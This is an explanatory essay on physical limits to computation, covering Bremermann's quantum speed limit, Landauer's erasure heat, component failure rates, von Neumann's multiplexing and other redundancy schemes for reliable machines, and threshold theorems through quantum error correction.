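# Physical limits on computation and machine intelligence from quantum uncertainty and component reliability

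## Bits, energy, uncertainty and failure rates

The laws of nature set physical limits on what any computing machine can do, however skilled its engineers. Around 1960, several people tried to estimate these limits to within a power of ten, using short calculations and well-known physics. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, used quantum theory to estimate how fast matter could process information. Engineers at RCA, the American electronics company, started from the fact that components break and asked how small they could get before a computer built from them became useless.

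Together, the two lines of work address how much computing a gram of matter can do in one second and how long such a machine will run before it makes an error. Answering this requires a unit of information, two formulas for energy, a rule about uncertainty and some arithmetic on failure rates.

### Bits and markers

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives, such as the result of a fair coin toss. A choice among n equally likely alternatives carries log₂ n bits. A choice among eight carries three bits, because three coin tosses are enough to pick one of them. If some alternatives are more likely than others, the choice carries less information on average, so log₂ n is the maximum for n alternatives.

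A machine must represent information physically. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, called the physical state that represents it a "marker", a term he credited to John von Neumann. Bremermann's examples were a hole in a punched card, the magnetization of a ferrite core, and a charged spot in a Williams tube (a cathode-ray tube used as memory). In a present-day memory chip, the marker is usually a small electric charge. A marker with n distinguishable states holds at most log₂ n bits, whatever its material.

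The amount of information that matter can carry depends on how finely its states can be distinguished. A voltage between zero and one volt can take infinitely many values, but a receiver that can only tell apart steps of a tenth of a volt can distinguish eleven, so it gets about three and a half bits. Quantum theory limits how finely any receiver can distinguish states.

"Processing" also needs a definition. Bremermann counted a bit as processed when it travelled over a channel inside the machine, for instance from the memory to the arithmetic unit. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Lloyd instead counted elementary logical operations, such as flipping a 0 to a 1. For the same energy, the two resulting limits differ only by a factor of four, which is negligible in calculations of this kind.

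### Energy and time

Planck's constant, h, ties energy to frequency. Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, gives its value as 6.6 × 10^-34 joule per hertz. Light of frequency ν comes in packets of energy

E = hν,

so orange light, at about 5 × 10^14 cycles per second, comes in packets of 3.3 × 10^-19 joule. Doubling the frequency doubles the energy of each packet. Computer engineers seldom had to think about this, because at a few billion cycles per second the packet is more than a thousand times smaller than the energy of random thermal motion at room temperature. Heat drowns out the quantum effects. Bremermann put the crossover for a machine at room temperature at a few trillion cycles per second, and the computers he knew ran at between a million and a billion.

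The other energy formula is Einstein's E = mc², where c is the speed of light. For one gram it gives about 9 × 10^13 joules, as much as a one-gigawatt power station delivers in 25 hours. That is all the energy a gram of matter at rest has, so a one-gram machine that carries its own power supply cannot use more. Lloyd points out that nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles, where it isn't used for logic. Using mc² therefore greatly overestimates the energy available to a real machine, which is acceptable when calculating an upper limit.

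The last piece of physics is the energy-time uncertainty relation. In its rough form it reads

ΔE · Δt ≥ h,

where ΔE is a spread in energy and Δt is a time. Bremermann took Δt to be the duration of a measurement. On that reading, a receiver that has only a nanosecond to look cannot separate two energy levels closer together than 6.6 × 10^-25 joule. Give it a femtosecond, a million times less, and the levels have to lie a million times further apart, at twice the energy of a packet of orange light. Fast distinctions need large energy gaps, and a gram has only so much energy to divide into gaps. Dividing its 9 × 10^13 joules by h gives about 1.4 × 10^47 per second, the ratio behind Bremermann's limit.

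The constant varies between sources. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) writes the relation with ħ, which is h divided by 2π, making the right-hand side about six times smaller. This difference does not matter in an order-of-magnitude argument. The meaning of Δt matters more, because physicists have since rejected the measurement interpretation and replaced it with another.

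### Failure rates

Estimating how long the machine will run requires a model of component failure, separate from the physics above. The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate λ, so a working component is equally likely to fail in any hour, whatever its age. Its mean time between failures (MTBF) is then 1/λ, and its chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). *Exponential*, a page in the reliability handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends the model for the long middle stretch of a product's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in.

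Now put N identical components together in such a way that the machine stops as soon as any one of them fails. Their failure rates add up, so the machine fails N times as often as a single component does:

MTBF of the system = MTBF of one component ÷ N.

According to NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, models like this one assume that components fail independently and that the first failure causes the whole system to fail. A power cut or an overheated cabinet violates the independence assumption because it disables many parts at once.

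In terms of probabilities, the same rule is that reliabilities multiply. A handbook on the site of NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-engineering command, traces this version to the German V-1 missile team in the Second World War. Engineers still sometimes call it Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a pioneer of the field. Electronics World's *Microelectronics Circa 1963* (1963) gives the example of three parts, each with a 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all three work is only 73 percent.

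For a given system failure rate, the MTBF required of each component rises with the number of components. In *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices*, the RCA researchers Wallmark and Marcus (1962) considered a "medium size computer" of 100,000 components that fails once a month on average. By the formula, each component must have an MTBF of 100,000 months, or a little over 8,300 years.

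A mean time between failures (MTBF) of 8,000 years describes a transistor's failure rate, not its lifespan. It means that among 100,000 working components about one fails per month, which an engineer can check by running many of them for a short time. Each component may still wear out after a few decades. The website Inst Tools gives the example of a pressure transmitter with a demonstrated MTBF of 136 years and a suggested useful life of 50 years.

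The one-month figure for the whole computer is an average over many runs. The chance of running for a full month without a failure is only e^(−1), or 37 percent, and half of all runs fail within about three weeks.

For a machine with a billion components, the same one-month target requires each component to have an MTBF of 83 million years. A designer can try to make the components more reliable or use fewer of them. Reducing the number of components was a large part of the early case for integrated circuits. The Martac 420, a missile-checkout computer that Electronics World describes, used them to cut 20,000 conventional parts to 5,000. If each new part is as reliable as the old ones, that reduction alone makes the computer's MTBF four times longer.

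### Two votes out of three

Redundancy means using more components or signals than the task needs, so that the machine can outvote or correct its errors. In the simplest scheme three copies of a unit do the same job and a voting circuit passes on the majority answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the voter is perfect. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. The sum is

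3p² − 2p³.

If each copy errs once in a hundred times, the majority vote is wrong about three times in ten thousand, a 34-fold improvement. If each copy errs one time in ten, the vote is still wrong about 2.8 percent of the time, which is less than a fourfold improvement. Voting gives no improvement when each copy errs half the time, and it makes things worse at higher error rates. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, concluded that redundancy makes a reliable machine more reliable but does little for an unreliable one, or even harms it.

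The formula applies both to passing errors, where noise corrupts a single answer, and to permanent breakdowns. With breakdowns, however, the chance that a given copy has failed grows with time and eventually passes one half, after which triplication makes the system less reliable. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has to run for as long as its own MTBF, about a hundred hours for systems of that period. A single machine completes such a run 37 percent of the time, but a fully triplicated computer does so only 31 percent of the time, because once one of the three copies has failed, the other two must both keep working. Three computers with a voter also have a mean time to failure one sixth shorter than that of a single computer.

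Their remedy was to vote more often and on smaller pieces. If the designer divides the computer into 60 equal modules, triplicates each one and takes a vote between modules, the chance of finishing the run rises to 95 percent. Each module is much more reliable than the whole computer, so p stays small throughout. Without redundancy, every component would have to last about twenty times longer to give the same chance.

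Voting circuits can also fail. With voters that survive the run 99.9 percent of the time, Lyons and Vanderkulk needed 67 modules instead of 60, and about 3.2 times as much equipment as the plain computer. Reliability peaks at 98.8 percent with around 1,000 modules. Beyond that, extra voters cause more failures than they prevent, and reliability falls towards zero as the computer is divided into ever more modules. Von Neumann had already asked in 1952 what happens if every part of a machine, including the voters, occasionally gives a wrong answer.

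### What an upper bound can show

Even a rough upper bound can show that a computation is impossible. Suppose someone proposes to process 10^60 bits in one second with one gram of matter. If the limit for that time and mass is anywhere near 10^47 bits, the proposal fails, and it would still fail if the limit were wrong by a factor of a million. Some of Bremermann's colleagues complained that his bound was too imprecise and asked for sharper estimates for specific systems. He agreed that those would be desirable, but argued that his bound was valuable because it applied to all machines, serial or parallel, however they were built.

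An upper bound does not show that anyone will get near it. A task that needs 10^40 bits from a gram in a second falls within the limit, but that is no reason to think it feasible. Before calculating the limits, Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever attain them. Ordinary laptops fall short partly because energy stays locked in their mass, and partly because they use billions of electrons to register a single bit. This makes them reliable and easy to manufacture, but it uses far more electrons than the physical limits require. Nearer-term forecasts also overestimate performance. Markov recalls that the semiconductor industry's roadmap once predicted 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation of chips, which actually ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. The obstacle was heat, not quantum uncertainty, and Intel dropped a 4-gigahertz project in 2004 for the same reason.

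A bound can also fail in the opposite direction, when people apply it to something it does not cover. Markov's example is the diffraction limit, which prevents a lens from focusing light to a spot much smaller than its wavelength. The smallest spot for the 193-nanometre light that chipmakers use is about 69 nanometres across, yet manufacturers used this light for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations, partly by distorting the mask so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The diffraction limit was correct, but people had wrongly assumed that the smallest spot also set the size of the smallest transistor. Any argument from a physical limit to a limit on computing is worth checking for a similar assumption.

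Speed, memory and heat are subject to different limits. In Lloyd's analysis, energy limits speed, while memory depends on entropy, which in effect counts the distinct states available to a system. A two-state marker that flips a trillion times a second does a lot of processing but stores only one bit. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joule. If a gram of matter processed 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second at room temperature and erased each one, it would have to give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Even if its entire mass were converted to energy, the gram could supply that power for less than a trillionth of a second. A machine that erases its bits can therefore be within the speed limit and still be unworkable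 because of the heat it would release. Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this heat.

Reliability differs in kind from the other three because its formulas contain no constants of nature, only the number of components, how often each one fails and how the designer has connected them. More equipment can improve reliability, though it cannot change h or c. Lyons and Vanderkulk could raise the chance of finishing a run from 37 to 95 percent by spending 3.2 times as much on equipment.

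## Reliable machines from unreliable parts, from 1952 to quantum error correction

In 1948 the largest electronic computers had about 20,000 switching elements, either vacuum tubes or relays, while the human nervous system has about 10^10 neurons. Von Neumann argued in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave that September, that engineers could not build a machine on the scale of a brain partly because their components failed too often. An injured nerve membrane usually repairs itself, but pieces of metal inside a computer sit close together at different voltages, and a small vibration can solder two of them together permanently.

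By von Neumann's estimates, even an ordinary computer needed parts far more reliable than a good telephone relay. A fast machine might carry out 10^12 elementary operations on a typical problem. In a microphone or a radar set, one faulty reaction in a million spoils about a millionth of the result, but in a computer, he estimated, a single error in nearly 30 percent of the steps can ruin the whole answer. The chance of error per operation therefore had to be far below 10^-12. Telephone engineers considered a relay excellent if it failed once in 10^9 operations, a rate that would produce a thousand failures in 10^12 operations. A machine with as many parts as a brain would have about a million times more chances to fail.

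### How errors accumulate

Von Neumann (1952) addressed the problem in five lectures at Caltech, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He treated error as a normal part of how a machine works. In his model, every gate (he called them "organs") gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε each time it acts, independently of the other gates and of its own past. The model only needs to cover ε up to one half, because a gate with a higher ε can be treated as a gate for the opposite function with error probability 1 − ε.

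A memory cell can keep one bit by feeding its output back into its input. In each cycle the bit flips with probability ε, so the cell's advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If ε is 1/200, the cell still holds the right value with probability 68 percent after 100 cycles and 50.3 percent after 500. By then its content is practically unrelated to what the machine stored. Von Neumann thought this loss of relevance was the real difficulty, more than wrong answers as such.

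The obvious defence is to triplicate the equipment and take a vote, this time with a voter that also errs with probability ε. If each of the three inputs is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the error of a perfect voter, and the other terms account for the voter's own mistakes. This arrangement has a noise threshold at ε = 1/6. If ε is below 1/6, repeated voting brings the error to roughly ε + 3ε², so gates that err 8 percent of the time give signals that are wrong about 10 percent of the time, however long the chain. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts to one half from any starting point.

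Reliability is harder to achieve in a useful network, which has to combine different signals as well as vote on copies of the same one. Von Neumann's rigorous version of the triplication scheme works only for ε below 0.73 percent. Each additional step in the chain of logic triples the number of gates, so a calculation 160 steps deep needs 3^160 gates, about 2 × 10^76, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. The output is never more reliable than the last gate, because no later gate can correct its errors.

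### Multiplexing

Von Neumann avoided both problems by replacing every wire with a bundle of N wires meant to carry the same signal. If at least 93 percent of them carry a pulse, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7 percent do, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. In a bundle of 14,000 wires, it takes nearly a thousand bad ones to cause a malfunction, so no single gate, including the last, matters much.

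Each gate in the original design becomes a row of N gates. The first gate takes one wire from each incoming bundle, the second takes another wire from each, and so on, and the N outputs form a new bundle. The row performs the logic but also lets errors grow. Von Neumann illustrated this with majority gates and bundles of five wires. Two incoming bundles represent "yes" and have four active wires each, while the third represents "no" and has none. A gate therefore gives a pulse only if both of its "yes" wires are active. If the dead wires in the two "yes" bundles are in different positions, only three of the five outputs are active, and the share of bad wires doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

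A restoring stage repairs this damage. It splits each wire of the bundle into three, shuffles all the resulting wires and feeds them in threes to N majority gates. If a fraction α of the incoming wires is active, the active fraction afterwards is about

3α² − 2α³,

the same formula as for the two-out-of-three vote. A bundle at 90 percent goes to 97.2 percent, and after a second pass to 99.8 percent. A bundle at 10 percent goes to 2.8 and then to 0.2. Von Neumann compared the stage to the amplifier tubes in electrical equipment, which do no logic but bring a weakened signal back to strength.

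The shuffle is needed because the formula is valid only if the three wires entering a gate are independent. Without it, an error in a circuit with feedback can repeatedly return to the gate that made it, and so persist. Von Neumann proposed a fixed wiring pattern that he thought would mix the wires well enough, but he did not prove it.

For the detailed calculation he used the gate now called NAND, whose output is off only when both inputs are on. Designers can build any logical function from NAND gates alone, and two inputs are easier to analyse than three. Because NAND inverts its input, restoration takes two rows of gates, so each gate of the original design becomes three rows, or 3N gates. The critical error rate here is 1.07 percent. If the gates err more often than that, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level no matter how thick the bundles are.

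For gates that err once in 200 operations, about half the critical rate, von Neumann gave these values:

| Wires per bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^-2 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10^-4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^-10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^-19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^-23 |

Michael Godfrey, who prepared the 2010 edition of the lectures, recalculated the column from von Neumann's own formula and got values up to about five times higher. This difference hardly affects the choice of N, because the table spans 21 powers of ten.

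### The machine with 2,500 tubes

Von Neumann's first example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every 5 microseconds on average and failing once in 200 operations. Together the tubes perform 2,500 × 200,000 = 5 × 10^8 operations a second, so without redundancy they would make 2.5 million errors a second.

He wanted the machine to run for 8 hours between errors. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, which makes 1.4 × 10^13 operations, so the chance of malfunction per operation may be at most about 7 × 10^-14. That value lies between the rows for 10,000 and 20,000 wires. Interpolating on the logarithm, von Neumann got N = 14,000. (Solving his formula directly gives about 14,200.)

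*The Brain and the Computer*, a chapter in a 1987 textbook, gives a replication factor of 20,000 for the same machine. The figure probably comes from von Neumann's general conclusion a page later that N was about 20,000, to within 30 or 40 percent, in every case that interested him.

With 14,000 wires per bundle, each original gate becomes 42,000 gates, so a machine that would need 2,500 reliable tubes needs 105 million unreliable ones. ENIAC, the US Army's computer at Aberdeen, had about 20,000 switching elements, weighed 30 tons and used 150 kilowatts. At the same weight and power per element, the multiplexed machine would weigh about 160,000 tons and use nearly 800 megawatts. Von Neumann called the technique impractical with the technology of the time, but allowed that future components might change that.

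Much higher reliability requires only modestly larger bundles. If N increases by a quarter, to 17,500, the malfunction rate falls by a factor of 1,600, and the average run lengthens from 8 hours to about a year and a half. Each tenfold gain in reliability takes about 1,100 more wires per bundle. A machine that performs ten times as many operations, because it is larger or runs for longer, therefore needs bundles about 8 percent thicker. Von Neumann conjectured that N need only grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and later theorems established the same logarithmic growth.

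### The brain as a multiplexed machine

His other example was the human nervous system. He assumed 10^13 basic elements, counting nerve fibre endings as well as whole cells, each acting ten times a second. Serious errors seemed so rare that he allowed one in 10,000 years. That makes 3.2 × 10^25 operations and an N of 28,000. If the 10^13 elements already include the redundant ones, N falls to 23,000. Shortening the time between errors from 10,000 years to six months lowers it only to 19,000. He did not rule out such numbers for components as small as neurons.

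He had many doubts, though. He thought multiplexing followed too rigid a plan, taken from mathematical logic. Nerves seem to transmit quantities by how often they fire, which is closer to an analog method than to binary digits, and part of the body's signalling is chemical. The chains of logic in the brain also looked short, with perhaps ten synapses between a sense organ and a muscle. He wrote that even plausible explanations of nervous reactions "should be taken with a very large grain of salt". He also called his own treatment of error unsatisfactory and hoped for a theory based on thermodynamics.

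Warren McCulloch, who in 1943 had published a logical theory of nerve nets with Walter Pitts, worked on the problem for the next decade at von Neumann's request. McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his scheme because it needed far too many neurons, and better ones than could be expected in a real brain. McCulloch mostly blamed the two-input gate. A neuron with two inputs can compare only one wire from each bundle, so a bad wire always causes some neuron in the next row to err. He said that with neurons that err once in 200 operations, von Neumann needed rows of 5,000 neurons, plus two more such rows for restoration, to limit mistakes to one in a million operations. (Von Neumann's table gives four in a million for that size.) Even one mistake in a million would mean about one mistake in each function every quarter of an hour in a person.

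McCulloch's collaborator Leo Verbeek let every neuron in a row receive all the wires of each bundle, and reached the same reliability with 10 neurons instead of 5,000. A neuron that receives the whole bundle can respond correctly despite a few bad wires, so errors do not build up from row to row. The remaining danger is that many neurons misfire together, and the chance that four or more out of ten do so is about one in eight million.

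The neurons in this comparison fail in the worst way, giving an output unrelated to their inputs. McCulloch also considered milder faults, such as a drifting firing threshold or a misplaced connection. Manuel Blum and Eugene Prange studied a row of N neurons, each with N inputs, feeding a single output neuron. For many input patterns, whether a given neuron fires doesn't affect the final result. With N = 100, these patterns make up at least 90 percent of the total in the first row and 98 percent in the output neuron, even for the hardest functions to compute. Such a net can tolerate limited faults without any errors, which is impossible when neurons have only two inputs.

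Von Neumann's assumption that errors are independent also had an obvious exception. According to *The Stability of Biological Systems*, he used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk. Alcohol affects all the neurons at once, so a majority vote among them does not help. In *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* ("anastomotic" means richly interconnected), McCulloch gave the example of breathing, which continues under surgical anaesthesia although thresholds in parts of the nervous system have risen by about 200 percent. He and Blum designed nets in which shifting all the thresholds together changes what every neuron computes but not the net's output. This protects against one particular shared fault, which the designer has to know about in advance.

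### Winograd and Cowan bring in coding

Verbeek's net still wastes most of its parts, because all ten neurons in a row compute the same thing. As the required reliability increases, the computation per neuron tends to zero. McCulloch compared this approach to repeating a message over a noisy telephone line until it gets through. Claude Shannon had shown in 1948 that a sender can do much better by coding many bits together, so that each bit of the message affects many of the transmitted symbols. The sender can then make errors as rare as desired while transmitting at a fixed rate, provided this rate is below the capacity of the line.

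Shannon's theory is difficult to apply to computation because it assumes perfect equipment for coding and decoding, and in a noisy computer that equipment is made of the same noisy gates as everything else. Shmuel Winograd and Jack Cowan addressed this problem in their 1963 monograph *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*. In their design, every row of neurons decodes what it receives, computes, and encodes the result for the next row. Each neuron takes part in several computations, and each computation is spread over many neurons. McCulloch compared asking for the function of one neuron in such a net to asking for the function of the third letter of words in English.

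Winograd and Cowan's scheme requires many more connections. They also assumed that a neuron does not make more errors when it has more inputs. McCulloch defended this assumption for brains, arguing that the neurons with the most connections are the largest and so the most stable. It is harder to defend for electronics, where a gate with more inputs contains more transistors that can fail. Their result therefore did not show that an engineer could achieve reliability with a fixed amount of hardware per operation.

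*Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) addressed the related problem of storing information in memories whose own parts are faulty. Gács (1986) pointed out that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it, and that reliable computation with unreliable components requires massive parallelism. A single processor working through a long list of bits returns to each one too late to preserve it.

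### The exact thresholds and the cost of noise

Von Neumann's critical rates belonged to his particular constructions, so a cleverer design might have tolerated more noise. Mathematicians later found the true thresholds for several kinds of gate. Most of the exact results concern formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that for formulas built from three-input gates the threshold is exactly 1/6, the value from von Neumann's rough argument about repeated voting. In 1998 William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger found the threshold for formulas of two-input NAND gates:

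(3 − √7)/4 ≈ 8.9 percent.

This is about eight times the 1.07 percent that multiplexing could tolerate. Evans and Leonard Schulman later extended Hajek and Weller's result to gates with any odd number of inputs. The threshold for five-input gates is about 23 percent.

Ordinary circuits use the same output in many places, and no design for them can tolerate a gate error rate above a certain limit. Evans and Schulman showed that a gate with error rate ε transmits at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it about any one input of the circuit. A gate with k inputs can receive this information through each of them. If k(1 − 2ε)² is less than one, each layer of gates loses more information to noise than the multiple inputs can make up for, and the information shrinks toward zero as the circuit gets deeper. This happens above an error rate of 14.6 percent for two-input gates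 and 21.1 percent for three-input gates.

Below the threshold, a circuit with L gates can be made reliable using on the order of L log L gates. Each of the original gates must fail with a probability of less than about 1/L, and since failure becomes exponentially rarer as copies are added, the number of copies per gate grows with log L. Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov obtained a bound of this form in 1977. In 1985 Pippenger showed that a constant factor, rather than log L, is enough for almost all Boolean functions. However, those functions are so complicated that even perfect circuits for them are impractically large.

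Some simple functions do require the logarithmic factor. Computing whether the number of ones among n bits is odd takes n − 1 perfect two-input gates. Pippenger, George Stamoulis and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1991 that with noisy gates the number must grow at least as fast as n log n. This is because every input affects the answer. If only a few gates read each input, then among very many inputs there will probably be one whose gates all misfire at once, and the circuit loses that bit. With an error rate of 1/200 and a trillion inputs, a rough calculation suggests that each input must be read five or six times.

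A factor proportional to the logarithm of the size grows slowly. Between a thousand gates and a trillion, log L increases only fourfold. So below the threshold, unreliability increases the number of parts needed but does not limit how large a machine can be. The theorems assume independent errors, though, and most of them treat wires of any length as perfect and requiring no resources. Gács's 1986 construction avoids long wires by using an array of simple cells that exchange signals only with nearby cells.

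### Noise in a machine that never erases

A computer that avoids Landauer's limit by never erasing anything has to be reversible, meaning that its outputs always determine its inputs. A restoring stage is not reversible, because it turns many slightly different bundles into nearly the same bundle and loses the information about which wires were wrong.

In 1996, Dorit Aharonov, Michael Ben-Or, Russell Impagliazzo and Noam Nisan studied noisy reversible circuits whose wires are all present from the start. They proved that the size of such a circuit must grow exponentially with its depth, so each additional layer multiplies the amount of hardware needed. Noise adds disorder at every step, and reversible gates can move the disorder between wires but cannot remove it, so eventually no clean wires remain. Under these conditions, only calculations with very few successive steps are practical.

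A noisy machine that has to run for a long time must therefore keep bringing in fresh bits or erasing old ones. The minimum heat from erasing them is small, but the machine generates it for every wire at every step. If noise flips a known bit with probability 1/200, it adds about 0.045 bit of uncertainty, and removing that uncertainty at room temperature releases at least 1.3 × 10^-22 joule.

### Quantum computers

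The same theorem applies to quantum computers, which are much more exposed to noise. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1, and noise can disturb the weights by any amount, including their relative sign. Quantum theory also forbids copying an unknown state, so the designer cannot make three copies of it. Measuring a qubit to check it destroys the combination. On Willow, the chip Google announced in December 2024, an operation on two qubits goes wrong roughly three times in a thousand.

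Peter Shor found a way round these obstacles in 1995. His code spreads the state of one logical qubit over nine physical ones. The machine measures only comparisons, such as whether two neighbouring qubits agree, which show where an error is without revealing the encoded state. The measurement also turns each of the small, continuous errors into either no error or a complete flip, which the machine can undo.

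The correcting operations are noisy too, as von Neumann's voters were. Between 1996 and 1998 Aharonov and Ben-Or, Alexei Kitaev, and Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek proved versions of the threshold theorem for quantum computers. One form of the argument runs as follows. Suppose a physical operation fails with probability p, and an encoded operation fails only if at least two of its parts do. The encoded failure rate is then about cp², where c counts the harmful pairs. Encoding the encoded qubits again gives c(cp²)², and after k levels the rate is

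(cp)^(2^k) / c.

If p is below 1/c, the failure rate falls sharply with each level, while the number of qubits grows by a constant factor per level. With p at half the threshold, five levels reduce the failure rate to about 2 × 10^-10 of the threshold value. Aharonov and her co-authors had shown that this requires a steady supply of fresh qubits.

Most experiments with superconducting chips use the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid and compares only neighbours. It tolerates physical error rates up to a threshold of about 1 percent. The code's size is given by its distance d, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the logical state without detection. A code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 qubits. Below the threshold, each increase of d by two divides the logical error rate by a roughly constant factor, but above it, a larger code raises the logical error rate.

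Google's team tested distances 3, 5 and 7 on Willow and found that each step cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. At distance 7, with 101 qubits, the error rate was 0.143 percent per correction cycle. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. If the factor stayed the same, reaching an error rate of one in a million per cycle would take a distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit.

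Other groups passed the threshold in 2025. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported a factor of 1.4 up to distance 7 on its superconducting processor Zuchongzhi 3.2. Researchers at Harvard and their partners measured a factor of 2.14 over four rounds of correction, using up to 448 neutral atoms held by laser light. These are short tests on one or a few logical qubits, so they support the theorem's scaling only over a small range.

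Google also ran a simpler code on Willow that protects against only one type of error, which allowed distances of up to 29. The error rate fell as expected but leveled off at about one failure in 3 × 10^9 cycles, or roughly one an hour. The remaining failures came from rare bursts that disturbed many qubits at once, and a larger code did not help against these.

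## Bremermann's limit on processing speed, 1960–1967

Redundancy can keep a machine of any size running correctly if errors are rare enough and independent, so the theorems about redundancy set no limit on how much a machine can compute. Hans Bremermann looked for a limit in quantum theory. He had trained in Germany as a specialist in complex analysis, spent a year on physics at Princeton, and joined the mathematics department at Berkeley in 1959. By November 1960 he was showing other researchers his conjecture that a machine can process at most about 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass.

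Bremermann published his conjectured speed limit in 1962, in the first half of a paper whose second half is about evolution. He had been trying to make computers solve equations by mutating and mating trial solutions as if they were organisms, but the process kept getting stuck. Because of the speed limit, he thought faster computers would not get around this by trying every possibility. The conjecture covers every data processing system, "whether artificial or living", so it applies to brains and cells as well as computers.

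### What counts as processing

Bremermann measured processing by the bits that travel over a machine's internal channels. He counted as channels both the wires between the memory and the arithmetic unit and the arithmetic unit itself, from its input terminals to its output terminals. In an analog computer, the channels run between integrators, curve readers and curve-drawing units. The processing rate is the total flow through all of a machine's channels, so a number that goes from memory to the arithmetic unit, through it and back to memory counts three times.

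Some part of the machine has to receive the signal at the end of every channel, and Bremermann equated receiving a signal with measuring it. The question then becomes how many bits a machine can measure per second, which quantum theory can help answer.

### Many small markers instead of one large one

Bremermann used energy levels as markers. Suppose the energy can range from zero to E_max, and a receiver can tell two energies apart only if they differ by at least ΔE. There are then n = E_max/ΔE distinguishable levels above zero, or n + 1 including zero, which carry log₂(n + 1) bits.

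One large marker is a poor use of the energy. Two markers with half the energy each carry 2 log₂(n/2 + 1) bits, which is more. With enough energy for eight steps, the possible divisions come out as follows:

| Markers | Levels in each | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |

Doubling the number of levels in a marker adds only one bit, while doubling the number of markers doubles the number of bits. The energy can be divided among at most n markers, because the receiver cannot distinguish a marker with less than ΔE from an empty one. Each marker is then either empty or one step up, so the machine holds n bits. For example, enough energy for a million steps gives about 20 bits in one marker, but a million bits in a million markers.

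This count assumes that each marker has its own fixed share of the energy. If the markers shared a common supply, a single step of energy placed in any one of 1,024 markers would carry ten bits.

### From energy to a rate

A machine of mass m has at most E_max = mc² to divide among its markers. For ΔE, Bremermann used the energy-time uncertainty relation, ΔE · Δt ≥ h, with Δt as the duration of the measurement. The number of bits the machine can measure during Δt is therefore at most

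n = E_max / ΔE ≤ mc² · Δt / h,

and dividing by Δt gives a rate of

mc²/h bits per second.

The measuring time cancels out, so the limit is the same for a few fast markers as for many slow ones. If a one-gram machine spends a nanosecond on each measurement, its energy is enough for 1.4 × 10^38 markers, and it can read all of them a billion times a second. If it spends a femtosecond, it can read them a million times more often, but each marker needs a million times more energy, so there are only 1.4 × 10^32. In both cases, the machine can make 1.4 × 10^47 readings per second.

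A receiver may also use markers other than energy levels, such as a voltage that changes with time or the arrival of a photon. Bremermann argued that measuring these also amounts to measuring energy, since E = hν converts any measurement of frequency into one of energy. Polarization and spin give a channel extra dimensions, and he treated such a channel as several ordinary channels that must share the same mc². He introduced this step with "it seems that" and did not prove it.

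Bremermann worked in centimetres, grams and seconds. One gram times the square of the speed of light is 8.99 × 10^20 ergs, and Planck's constant is 6.63 × 10^-27 erg-second. Dividing the energy by Planck's constant gives 1.36 × 10^47. Bremermann rounded the energy up to 10^21 ergs, which gives 1.5 × 10^47, and then rounded again to 2 × 10^47. Rounding up is safe for an upper limit, and the published figure is about one and a half times the exact ratio.

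### A computer the size of the Earth

Bremermann had heard the argument that there must be some limit to what a computer can do because the number of elementary particles in the universe is finite. He thought this was probably true but wanted a figure for the limit, so he imagined that the whole Earth was a computer that had been running since the planet formed.

The Earth's mass is just under 6 × 10^27 grams, so it could process at most 1.2 × 10^75 bits per second. A year has about π × 10^7 seconds, a convenient approximation that is within half a percent of the true value. For the age of the Earth he allowed 10^9 to 10^10 years. With the upper figure, the total is

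1.2 × 10^75 × 3.1 × 10^17 ≈ 4 × 10^92,

which he rounded up to 10^93 bits. With the exact ratio mc²/h and the modern age of 4.5 billion years, the total is 1.2 × 10^92. The difference hardly matters for his purpose, since 10^93 is about 2^309: a search through every setting of 309 on-off switches, at one bit per setting, would use up the whole allowance, and an extra factor of eight is worth three more switches.

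The limit also applies to life, because every cell and nervous system that has existed on Earth was part of the planet's mass. By this argument, all of biological evolution has processed fewer than 10^93 bits.

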